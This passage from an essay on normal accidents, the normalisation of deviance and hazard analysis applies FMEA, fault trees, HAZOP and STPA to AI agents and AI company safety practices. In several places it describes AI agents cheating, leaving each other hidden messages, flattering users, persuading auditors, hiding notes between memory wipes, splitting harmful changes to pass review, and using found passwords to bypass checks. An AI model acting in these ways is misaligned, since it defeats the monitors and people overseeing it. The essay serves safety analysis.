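Teams of agents have more of the features on Perrow's list. They share files and services, each agent's output becomes another's input, and many run on the same model. At OpenAI, agents used a service for installing software to leave each other messages, which its designers hadn't planned. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied a cheat after seeing a teammate succeed with it.

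In Perrow's theory, accidents are rare because they happen only when failures coincide by chance. An AI agent that keeps trying to finish a task may search through combinations of weaknesses until one works. With capable agents, an unlikely combination may therefore turn up sooner than his theory implies.

Most recorded failures in teams of AI agents are mundane. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of seven systems into 14 types. Roughly a third arose between agents, such as when one ignored what another had told it. The rest came mainly from poor instructions or design and from weak checking of results. These were failed tasks, not accidents, and an agent that ignores a message is more like a broken part than an unexpected interaction between working parts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues,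 covers more dangerous possibilities, including conflict and collusion between agents, but much of its evidence comes from experiments and from analogies such as the flash crash.

The people who deploy agents largely decide how tightly coupled they are. There is plenty of slack when each agent edits a separate copy of some code and a person or a test checks the changes before they are merged, but very little when agents trade or change live servers in response to each other. Developers can add delays, spending limits and points where everything stops, though these reduce the speed that made the agents attractive.

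### What would count against Perrow

A long period without accidents can't refute a theory that says they will happen eventually. Anyone can also protect the theory by reclassifying an accident that doesn't fit it as an avoidable mistake. To test the theory, researchers would have to rate systems for complexity and coupling before looking at their accidents, and have people who don't know the ratings decide which accidents came from interactions. Perrow cites a study of oil and chemical plants by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that tried to measure complexity and coupling and supported his theory.

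It would count against Perrow's theory if complex, tightly coupled systems had no more accidents of this kind per hour of operation than simpler systems with similar maintenance and management. It would also count against the theory if such accidents became steadily rarer in a system that stayed just as complex and tightly coupled. Aviation comes close to this second case. In 2001 Perrow wrote that the growth of air travel guaranteed catastrophic accidents every month, most of them preventable. By 2017 passenger numbers had more than doubled, and no scheduled passenger jet anywhere had a fatal crash that year. His forecast was wrong, but the improvement may have come mostly from preventing ordinary failures, which his theory allows.

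For AI agents, the comparison would need records that hardly exist. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents usually leave out the agent's written reasoning, and they want developers to keep logs of the agent's actions for investigators. Without these records, nobody can tell whether the harm came from one agent's mistake or from the combined actions of several agents.

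## Organisations that grow used to danger

Perrow blamed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on large, avoidable mistakes, so he did not count it as a normal accident. Diane Vaughan explained those mistakes differently in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), arguing that engineers and managers gradually came to accept a known fault as ordinary because the shuttle kept coming back. She called this acceptance of warning signs the normalisation of deviance.

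### The O-ring record

Each shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which workers assembled from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint, and putty was supposed to shield them from the burning fuel. The designers did not expect hot gas to reach the O-rings.

The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had calculated that a joint would close under pressure, but in a 1977 test it opened. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers thought the effect would cause no serious problem, and the two sides were still arguing about its size when Challenger was lost.

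NASA recovered the boosters from the sea after most flights and inspected their O-rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the record of those inspections in 1986.

| Launch | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas ate 1.3 mm into a first ring | NASA kept flying and did not mention it at the top-level review for the next flight |
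| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Thiokol calculated a maximum of 2.3 mm and noted that a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 2.4 mm missing |
| January 1985 | Soot passed a first ring and heat reached the second, after the coldest launch so far | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, the first ring never sealed and lost 4.3 mm; the second eroded too | Marshall imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |
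| October 1985 | Nozzle erosion, and soot past the first ring in two other joints | Nobody mentioned it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| 12 January 1986 | More erosion | Eleven days later, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed, by mistake according to the project manager |

The design allowed no damage to the rings, but the 1984 calculation set a permitted amount. When the damage in April 1985 far exceeded that amount, engineers reasoned that the calculation had assumed the first ring would seal, and that the leak check before launch had been too gentle to reveal a bad one, so they raised its pressure. But the check blew holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas reach the rings. The joints between segments were damaged on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights after Marshall raised the leak-check pressure for those joints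 in 1984.

NASA at first classed the second ring as a backup. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the ring might not seal once the joint had opened, so the joint no longer met NASA's redundancy rule. Officials signed a waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch.

On the night before Challenger's last flight, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold could stiffen the rubber. According to *Power to Explore*, the Marshall center's official history, company executives and Marshall managers rejected calls for a delay. They had compared the temperatures of flights with damage, which ranged from 12 to 24 °C, and saw no pattern. They left out the undamaged flights. All four launches at 17 °C or below had damaged rings, against 3 of 20 at 19 °C or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

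7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21,

or about 1 in 300. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the dividing line comes from looking at the results. The count also covers only the joints between segments, and the worst nozzle damage happened on a warm day. On 28 January 1986 the joints were at about −1 °C. Gas escaped through one of them, and all seven people aboard died.

### Did managers knowingly break the rules?

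Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared flying with the fault to Russian roulette. Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that nobody at NASA saw it that way. A damaged flight was often followed by a clean one, so the latest repair seemed to have worked. Engineers dismissed the cold of January 1985 as freak weather. Later, damage became so common that it looked normal. Staff also believed they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed the procedures, including the one for waivers.

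Vaughan's best evidence is that NASA stopped flights for faults it considered clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. Schedule and budget mattered indirectly, by leaving no time to study a fault that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior officials depended on summaries from the project groups whose judgement they were supposed to check. She calls this structural secrecy, because no individual has to hide anything.

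Parts of the commission's record don't fit this account. Vaughan writes that everyone at the agency knew about the O-rings, but NASA's chief engineer testified that he would have insisted on a redesign if he had known the second ring was unreliable. NASA's rules required Marshall to report its launch constraint to the level above, but it did not. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his vice president in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order". That December his colleague Brian Russell wrote to Thiokol's project director, Al McDonald, asking for the problem to be closed, though it was still unsolved. Four days later McDonald asked NASA to close it. Russell later told the commission that he wrote the letter because he was asked to.

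Vaughan's account works best for the years up to 1984, because by mid-1985 several of the people closest to the joint no longer thought the damage was normal. It is harder to explain why they couldn't stop the flights.

### Foam on Columbia

The shuttle's fuel tank was coated in insulating foam, and the heat shield beside it was so soft that a thumbnail could mark it. The design rules therefore prohibited the tank from shedding debris. But debris hit Columbia on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, and technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. NASA came to treat foam strikes as a repair job between flights, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Managers called a new strike "in-family" if it resembled strikes that shuttles had already survived.

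In October 2002 a piece of foam about 30 centimetres long broke off near the struts that held the shuttle to its tank, and gouged the insulation on a booster. NASA had classed every earlier loss of this kind that it knew of as an anomaly, which someone had to resolve before the next launch. This time managers only asked for a study, and let its deadline slip until after two more flights. Delaying a launch would have upset the timetable for the International Space Station.

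The case for flying was that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a fault that destroys 1 flight in 100 will spare 112 in a row about a third of the time. NASA's safety office also put the chance of losing foam from that place at 1 per cent, but the board found losses on 7 of the 72 flights with pictures good enough to tell, or about 10 per cent.

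The second of those two flights was Columbia's. Foam hit its wing 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003. Managers declined to request pictures of the damage from orbit, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven aboard.

Vaughan worked for the board and wrote its chapter comparing Challenger and Columbia, so that chapter is not independent support for her theory. The flight records, however, do show the same loosening of standards in both cases. The board found no series of worried memos about foam like the one Thiokol's engineers had written before Challenger, so Columbia is the purer example of normalisation.

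### Incubation and drift

In Barry Turner's account of British disasters, people's beliefs about danger, and the precautions based on them, seem good enough at first. During what Turner calls the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but nobody notices them or puts them together. Then a trigger exposes them all at once. At Aberfan in Wales in 1966, a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school and nearby houses, killing 144 people, 116 of them children. Three years earlier, a council engineer had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school. The board paid close attention to hazards underground but had no policy for keeping its waste heaps stable.

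While Turner explained why people overlook the signs, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained in a 1997 paper why an organisation moves towards danger in the first place. He pictured its way of working as a point inside three boundaries. Past the first, the organisation goes broke; past the second, the work is more than the staff can bear; past the third, accidents happen. Managers move the point away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and staff move it away from the second by finding easier ways to do the job. Both tend to move it towards the third, the only boundary people can't feel as they approach it.

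Defence in depth makes the third boundary even harder to find. Someone who skips a check sees no ill effect because the other safeguards still work. They also don't know that a colleague elsewhere has skipped a different check. Rasmussen thought telling people to be careful would do little against constant pressure, and it was better to make the boundary visible and let people practise near it. But his model has no units, so it can't measure how far an organisation is from an accident. Almost any accident will also fit the model afterwards.

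### Chernobyl's control rods

Control rods slow a nuclear reaction by absorbing neutrons. At Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, most rods had a length of graphite hanging beneath them. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water. When a rod was fully out, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water below. As the rod started back in, the graphite pushed this water out, and the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up. An emergency shutdown could therefore raise the power before lowering it, and the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

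Engineers discovered the effect in 1983 at Ignalina in Lithuania, which had the same type of reactor. Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident* adds that tests in December 1983 also revealed it in Chernobyl's own Unit 4. According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, the chief designer told the other plants about the effect. He promised to change the rods, and his organisation said it would restrict how many could be fully withdrawn. Neither happened, and the advisers concluded that "apparently the matter was forgotten". Many people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

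They arose on 26 April 1986, during a test at low power with almost all the rods out. A rule required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff understood the rule as a way to keep the power evenly spread, not as a condition for a safe shutdown. The computer that calculated this margin took 10 to 15 minutes and stood about 50 metres from the controls. The shutdown order probably turned a dangerous rise in power into an explosion, though the advisers could not be certain.

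Soviet officials had blamed the operators in 1986, and the agency's advisers had largely believed them. In the revised report, the advisers withdrew several charges. For instance, no rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts, although they thought one should have. They still condemned the crew for changing the test on the spot. The designers of the rods had a clear warning and did not act on it, and no regulator was strong enough to make them. This differed from the O-ring case, in which people had been reassured by years of harmless damage.

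### Safety culture

The same advisers coined the term "safety culture" in their first report on Chernobyl. In 1991 they defined it, roughly, as the attitudes and habits that ensure safety problems take priority over everything else and get the attention they deserve. They held managers and national lawmakers responsible for creating it.

American regulators took up safety culture in earnest after workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held the pressure. Deposits from the leak had been clogging filters for years, and staff had got used to changing them. The same plant had also had an incident similar to the Three Mile Island accident before that accident occurred. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission added safety culture to its inspections in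 2006 and published a policy on it in 2011, which sets expectations but is not binding. A 2014 European Union directive requires member states to make regulators and plant owners promote safety culture.

Inspectors can't measure attitudes the way they measure the thickness of steel. After the Columbia accident, NASA hired a contractor to survey its culture, wanting data within six months and a transformed culture within three years. Only 40 per cent of staff answered. Vaughan objected that people inside a culture can't see much of it. She recommended outside observers who would spend time at the agency and be replaced every year so that they didn't get used to its ways too.

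### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus aircraft the following July. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but within weeks it decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s.

The new engines were bigger and sat further forward, which made the nose rise too easily at steep angles. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS that tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The first version acted only when two kinds of measurement both indicated an extreme manoeuvre. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped one of the measurements and let it move the tail about four times as far. MCAS now depended on one sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two.

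Boeing assumed that if MCAS went wrong, pilots would recognise a familiar fault in the tail controls and respond within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. The NTSB later found that Boeing had not simulated the other alarms a broken sensor would set off, although the experience of the Air France 447 crew had already shown that such alarms matter.

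Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if those pilots needed it. Boeing got the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who decided on training did not know that MCAS now worked at low speeds.

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf, because it has too few engineers and the manufacturers' own engineers know the designs best. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. In an internal survey that year, 39 per cent of the Boeing respondents who did this work said they had felt undue pressure.

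On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 led MCAS to push the nose down more than twenty times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA estimated that without a repair the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down again on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The pilots cut power to the tail's motor, as the procedure required, but were flying too fast to adjust the tail by hand. All 157 people aboard died.

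The MAX fits Rasmussen's model better than Vaughan's. Boeing was under heavy commercial pressure, and MCAS grew more powerful while its safety analysis lagged behind. But Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, which is not an honest drift in standards. A jury acquitted the one who went on trial. The four months between the crashes look much more like the shuttle, because everyone responsible knew about the fault and judged it tolerable until the repair was ready. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020.

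### Changed commitments at AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, compete at least as hard as Boeing and Airbus, and several have loosened earlier promises. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

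Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed the security standard for that model to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The timing resembles that of the O-ring waiver. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if others did not, and turned some of its plans into public goals. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped while competitors continued.

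He may be right, since if the most careful company paused, a less careful one could take the lead. But critics of NASA's recovery after Columbia warned about such changes. If requirements become "goals" when they prove hard to meet, they wrote in a document published by SpaceRef, "it sends a strong message to everyone that nothing is mandatory".

Release schedules have also tightened. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI gave some safety testers only days with new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later, saying the first release was experimental. Shorter testing isn't necessarily worse, but some problems with GPT-4 reportedly emerged only after two months.

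The closest parallel to the shuttle is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter its users. OpenAI later disclosed that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because its formal evaluations and trials with users looked good, and afterwards called this the wrong decision. Thiokol's engineers had also had a worry they couldn't support with numbers. Unlike a shuttle launch, the update could be reversed, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

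Former staff such as David Robinson, who left OpenAI in 2026, describe pressure from the inside. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from a safety team at Anthropic that February, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. These accounts are useful, but they are a skewed sample because contented employees rarely publish their reasons for staying.

Most of this evidence shows companies openly changing their policies under competition, not staff ceasing to notice danger. A possible sign of the latter is the habit of reporting a new model's rate of cheating next to its predecessor's. This is a natural way to show progress, but it also makes the last model the standard, much as each surviving O-ring became the standard for the next.

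### The trouble with hindsight

After an accident, an old memo can seem to have predicted it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out judge that outcome to have been more likely, and don't realise that the knowledge has influenced them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board applied this to Feynman's remark about Russian roulette, which it thought "only possible in hindsight". The shuttle had anomalies on every mission, and most had no serious consequences. Nobody has counted how many equally alarming memos concerned parts that never failed, so nobody knows how much a memo like Boisjoly's should have raised the estimated risk.

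The objection is much stronger for the foam, which worried few engineers beforehand, than for the O-rings, the control rods and the second MAX crash. In each of those three, somebody had identified the specific danger in writing before it killed anyone or, with the MAX, before it killed anyone else. The FAA made its estimate of 15 crashes before Flight 302 crashed, so hindsight about that crash did not influence it.

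A developer can guard against both hindsight and drift by writing down, before it tests a model, which result would stop the release. Some AI companies now let in outside inspectors, who could then compare the test result with that original limit even if staff have since come to accept a looser one.

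## Methods for finding hazards before an accident

A limit a developer writes down before a test guards only against dangers somebody has already thought of. Engineers therefore use methods for examining a system in a fixed order, so that they consider dangers they might otherwise overlook. The four best known methods differ mainly in whether the analyst starts from a part, an accident, a step in a process or a command.

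Suppose a company lets an AI agent change and release the software that runs its online shop. The agent writes a change, a server tests it, and an engineer reads and approves it. A release tool then installs it on the live computers. A second AI model, the monitor, reviews the agent's work and warns the engineer about anything suspicious. The engineer can stop the agent at any time.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

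The US military published a procedure for failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in 1949. Analysts start with a design description that lists the system's parts. They record in a long table how each part could fail, what might cause the failure and what effect it would have, working up from the smallest parts to the whole system.

One row of the shop's table would cover a crash of the test server. A crashed server reports no errors, and a carelessly designed release tool may treat that as a pass and install untested software. The analysts would recommend that the tool wait for an explicit pass.

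They could easily miss a danger in which no part fails. Suppose the monitor reviews each job after the agent has finished it, and the release tool installs approved changes at once. Both work as designed, but customers are already using a bad change by the time the monitor warns about it.

Analysts usually rank the failures by scoring severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, often from 1 to 10, and multiplying the three scores. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* why the product is unreliable. The scores only put failures in order, so a severity of 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 4. A failure that scores 3 for severity, 8 for likelihood and 8 for detection has a product of 192, and so does one that scores 8, 3 and 8. If both severities rise by one point, the first product becomes 256 and the second only 216,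 so the less severe failure now ranks higher.

Multiplying the scores can also rank rare disasters low. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) scored failures of a car's collision-avoidance system on scales of 1 to 5. An attacker posing as one of the car's sensors got the maximum severity but a low likelihood, so its overall score was only 15 out of 125, while some ordinary software defects scored 80.

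### Fault trees

Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s to study the Minuteman missile. A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause an accident. Analysts put the accident at the top, work out what could directly cause it, and do the same for each cause until they reach events they don't need to break down further. At each step, they mark whether the causes must occur together or whether any one is enough.

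Suppose the accident is a harmful change reaching the shop's customers. The agent has to write such a change (*H*). Then either the tests miss it (*T*) and the engineer approves it (*E*), or the agent has found a password for the release tool and skips both checks (*P*). With "and" written as multiplication and "or" as addition,

harmful release = *H* × (*T* × *E* + *P*) = (*H* × *T* × *E*) + (*H* × *P*).

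Each product on the right is a minimal cut set, a set of events that together cause the accident but would not if any one of them were removed. The first set contains three events and the second only two, so the analysts learn that one stray password would defeat both checks. If they have data on failures, they can also estimate how likely each combination is.

Teikari (2014) points out in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* that the method gives no guidance on which accident to put at the top of the tree. The trees also grow quickly. In Teikari's example, the tree for a tank fed by two pumps, each with four ways to fail, already has 16 minimal cut sets.

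A team worried about bad releases is unlikely to draw a fault tree for the slow loss of its own skill. After the agent has been changing the shop's software for two years, the engineers might no longer understand it well enough to repair it themselves, but no single event would mark when this happened. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against fault trees for an AI coding agent partly because a gradual loss of control may have no clear trigger.

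### Hazard and operability studies

Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s. A team of about five or six people, with an experienced leader, goes through a process one step at a time. The team states what each step is meant to do, then uses a fixed list of guide words to imagine how it could go differently. For the step "the agent releases a change that the engineer has approved", part of the result might look like this.

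| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The agent releases nothing | An urgent security repair doesn't reach the shop |
| More | The agent releases hundreds of changes a day | The engineer approves them without reading them |
| As well as | The agent changes the tests as well as the program | The tests pass because they no longer check for the fault |
| Early | The agent releases a change before the engineer answers | Customers get software nobody has read |

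The second row is realistic, since the people who tested Claude Code refused fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests grew.

Guide words work less well if part of the system pursues its own aim. An agent could split a harmful change across ten small releases that the engineer reads and approves one by one, so every step goes as intended. Carlucci and colleagues decided against HAZOP because it assumes a clear design intent and no adversary.

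### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) in the early 2000s to look for unsafe control actions as well as broken parts. A control action is a command that one person or part gives to another. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. For each command, they consider four ways it could be unsafe, then work out what could cause each one.

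The engineer's command to stop the agent, for example, can go wrong in four ways. She may fail to give it while the agent is doing damage. She may give it when the agent is halfway through moving customer records, and leave them unreadable. She may give it too late, after a harmful change has gone live. Or she may let the agent start again before anybody has found the fault.

When analysts ask why the command might come too late, they find that the monitor reports after the agent has finished, while the engineer believes it reports before. The FMEA team could easily miss this danger. A good team could have listed a late warning as a failure of the monitor, but STPA makes timing harder to overlook because analysts have to consider it for every command. Carlucci and colleagues found much the same problem in their own STPA. Staff may shut an agent down too late because their decision procedure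 is slow or because a warning is waiting in a queue. They note that both Anthropic and OpenAI have described monitoring their internal agents after a session ends.

Analysts using STPA can miss any connection they omit from the diagram, such as the one OpenAI's agents made by leaving each other messages in a service for installing software. The method also produces long lists that don't show which item is most likely.

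### Comparing the methods

Several teams have reported that STPA reveals hazards that older methods missed. Researchers from MIT and Japan's space agency applied it to an unmanned cargo spacecraft. According to Teikari, they found every cause listed in the existing fault trees and others, such as delayed commands. An STPA study of a new American air traffic procedure produced 19 safety requirements that were in neither of the two official analyses. Leveson's own introduction to STPA describes a trial by the Electric Power Research Institute on a nuclear plant design. Only the STPA analysts found a scenario that, unknown to them, had happened at a plant of that design.

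These comparisons were not entirely fair to the older methods. Sulaman and colleagues point out that people involved in developing STPA had carried out earlier comparisons. In the spacecraft and air traffic studies, they compared new analyses with existing ones by other people, so skill and effort may explain part of the difference. A longer list of hazards also isn't always more useful. Song, a master's student in Canada, applied STPA to a shutdown system at the Darlington nuclear plant and found more hazards than an earlier FMEA had, but none of the additional hazards was particularly significant.

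*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) made a more even comparison of fault trees, FMEA and STPA. It divided 21 students into three groups, and each group used each technique once, on a different system each time. The students wrote safety requirements for the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision warnings. On average, students using STPA produced 44 per cent of all the requirements, against 33 per cent with FMEA and 23 per cent with fault trees.

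Those three shares add up to 100 per cent, so they appear to compare the lengths of the lists and don't show what proportion of the real hazards anyone found. Students also spent longer on STPA, an average of 116 minutes against 94 for FMEA, and wrote only about a tenth more requirements per minute with it. The task suited STPA, which Leveson designed with software in mind, whereas engineers devised the other two methods for hardware. The result is still decent evidence that beginners write more software requirements with STPA in a two-hour session.

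In the study by Sulaman and colleagues, one author had already analysed the collision-avoidance system with STPA. The first step of that analysis identified 14 inadequate control commands or events (Sulaman et al., *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*). A second author then analysed the same system with FMEA, without looking at the earlier results. The two analyses took about the same time and gave similar results.

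When only one analyst applies each method, the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the analyst, which may be large. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) cites a study in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process and their lists had only a few risks in common.

Potts and colleagues also estimated how much such lists leave out. They brought together two matched groups of five staff from a London service for patients on blood thinners. One group spent six hours on a hospital version of FMEA and listed 72 risks. The other spent two hours on the Structured What-If Technique, a quicker method that uses guide words, and listed 61. Fewer than half of the risks on either list also appeared on the other.

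If a partial match counts as half, the FMEA group found 37 per cent of the other group's risks. If the 72 risks it found were also 37 per cent of all the risks in the service, the total would be 72 / 0.37, or about 195. The researchers' more careful formula gives 190. The two lists together contain only about 110 different risks, so about 80 would be on neither. This estimate assumes that the groups found risks independently. If some risks are easy for everyone to see, just as some inputs were hard for all of Knight and Leveson's students, the lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the true total is higher than 190.

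### An AI company's own agent

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) writes that AI companies' published safety policies mention expert workshops and internal discussions but describe no systematic way of finding hazards. To show what such a method could add, Mylius took a scenario from *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

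In the scenario, an AI company runs research experiments with an agent it doesn't trust. The agent can browse the web and read and change secret code, and the company fears the agent will leak the code. A weaker but trusted model and a second copy of the agent check its work, and people audit whatever looks suspicious. Software wipes the agent's memory, and the team in charge of the safeguards can shut everything down.

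Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards and drew the control structure. He found several unsafe control actions for each command in the structure and traced four of those actions to possible causes.

| Unsafe control action | How it could come about |
|---|---|
| The team shuts the agent down too late after an attempted theft | Managers want an urgent project finished, and security staff lack the authority to overrule them |
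| The command to wipe the agent's memory doesn't work | The reset function has a bug, and nothing confirms that the memory is empty |
| The auditor reports that a malicious piece of work is trustworthy | The agent persuades the auditor, who always reviews the same agent and whose decisions nobody checks |
| The agent stores information in files between memory wipes | The code review overlooks small, frequent changes to files the agent may edit |

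The earlier safety case by Korbak and colleagues left several such causes implicit, though they did not intend it to be exhaustive. It would be stronger if it addressed, for instance, the auditor's openness to persuasion or the security staff's lack of authority, neither of which would show up in a test of the model alone. It also helps to examine several commands together, because even a perfect memory wipe achieves little if the agent can leave itself notes in the company's files.

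The incident at OpenAI suggests that hidden storage is a realistic hazard, although the agents there were writing to each other rather than to themselves. The incident doesn't show that only STPA could have revealed the hazard. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have led to similar results, and he did not try them on the same scenario.

A common objection to STPA is the time it takes. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA on the reliability of the company's services. They found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This judgement was made with hindsight, and one of the two people who reported it co-wrote the STPA handbook. Older methods take time too. In a six-month hospital trial described in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff proposed 19 topics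 for FMEA but completed only eight, and dropped seven because participants had no time.

### Gaps in what developers look for

Carlucci and colleagues went further into how an AI company is organised. They pieced together a description of a typical developer from public documents and first checked whether its arrangements were complete. The documents named someone who could temporarily extend an agent's use before an audit, but nobody who could restrict it. They also named the systems that enforce access rules, but not who keeps the rules up to date. A company may well have such people without saying so, so the researchers treat these gaps as questions for the developer.

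They also used a method of Hollnagel's for finding how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause problems. They found four dangers that require neither a failure nor a scheming agent. Under constant pressure to work faster, a company may gradually loosen several safeguards at once. It may start using a new model while its monitoring is still tuned to the old one. An engineer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code tends to check whether the code matches the explanation, instead of judging the code independently. And as the agent writes more of the company's tests and documentation, its own habits become the standard for judging its next change. The researchers have not confirmed that any of the four happens in practice. They also didn't run the older methods they had set aside, so their work can't show which method is best for AI.

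*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) is a broad survey that includes a review of how frontier developers identify hazards. It found that many developers' safety policies concentrate on a model's capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and its tendencies, such as undermining safeguards. Developers pay less systematic attention to the tools and access that people give the model, such as the password left for the agent in the shop example.

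The review lists several open problems. Engineers developed the classical methods for bounded, predictable systems, and these methods are hard to apply to general-purpose models. Many harms appear only after other companies have built a model into their products, long after its developer first assessed it. Analysts are also supposed to record how well each safeguard works, but many AI safeguards are too new to have a track record. Ziosi and colleagues say who should work on each problem but deliberately propose no solutions.

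### Hazards nobody thought of

Analysts can list only the hazards they can imagine, whichever method they use. Guide words help mainly with the step the team is examining. At the London clinic, neither the guide-word group nor the FMEA group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinic took blood samples. Both also largely missed poor communication with family doctors, which earlier investigations had identified as a key problem. Both groups worked from a diagram that covered only the tasks under the service's control. Potts and colleagues advise teams to write down concerns that fall outside the diagram and regularly reconsider what it should cover.

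Outside reviewers can notice what a team has left out, if they have time to review its work. Shebl and colleagues studied two hospital teams that used FMEA to examine how staff gave two antibiotics. The researchers then asked 56 other health workers to review the results, and only three replied. One, a senior doctor, pointed out that the teams had left out failures such as not checking for allergies.

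The same teams left out missed doses, the failure staff had most often reported to the hospital's incident database. Reading the database first would have filled that gap. But such databases contain only past events that somebody chose to report. Ziosi and colleagues warn that many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most public attention rather than the most likely or most serious ones. Catalogues of possible AI risks cover more ground, but readers can mistake a long catalogue for a complete one.

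Some analysts now use AI models to suggest how hazards could arise. Carlucci and colleagues used one language model to suggest causes of each unsafe command and another to group the suggestions. They caution that this can skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs hazard analysis. The hazards include a tampered system description that distorts the analysis, and a report emailed while the tool's own checks still show errors. An AI model can suggest far more scenarios than a tired team at the end of a workshop. However, models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so the shop's engineers should not assume that a model will suggest the dangers that their agent and its monitor would both miss.

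## Showing that a system is safe enough

To decide whether a system is safe enough to use, a regulator needs a list of its hazards and either an estimate of how often they will cause harm or a convincing argument that they rarely will. In the 1970s, American nuclear engineers tried to estimate the risk of a core meltdown, an accident that had never happened in the type of commercial reactor they were building.

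### The odds of a core melt

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

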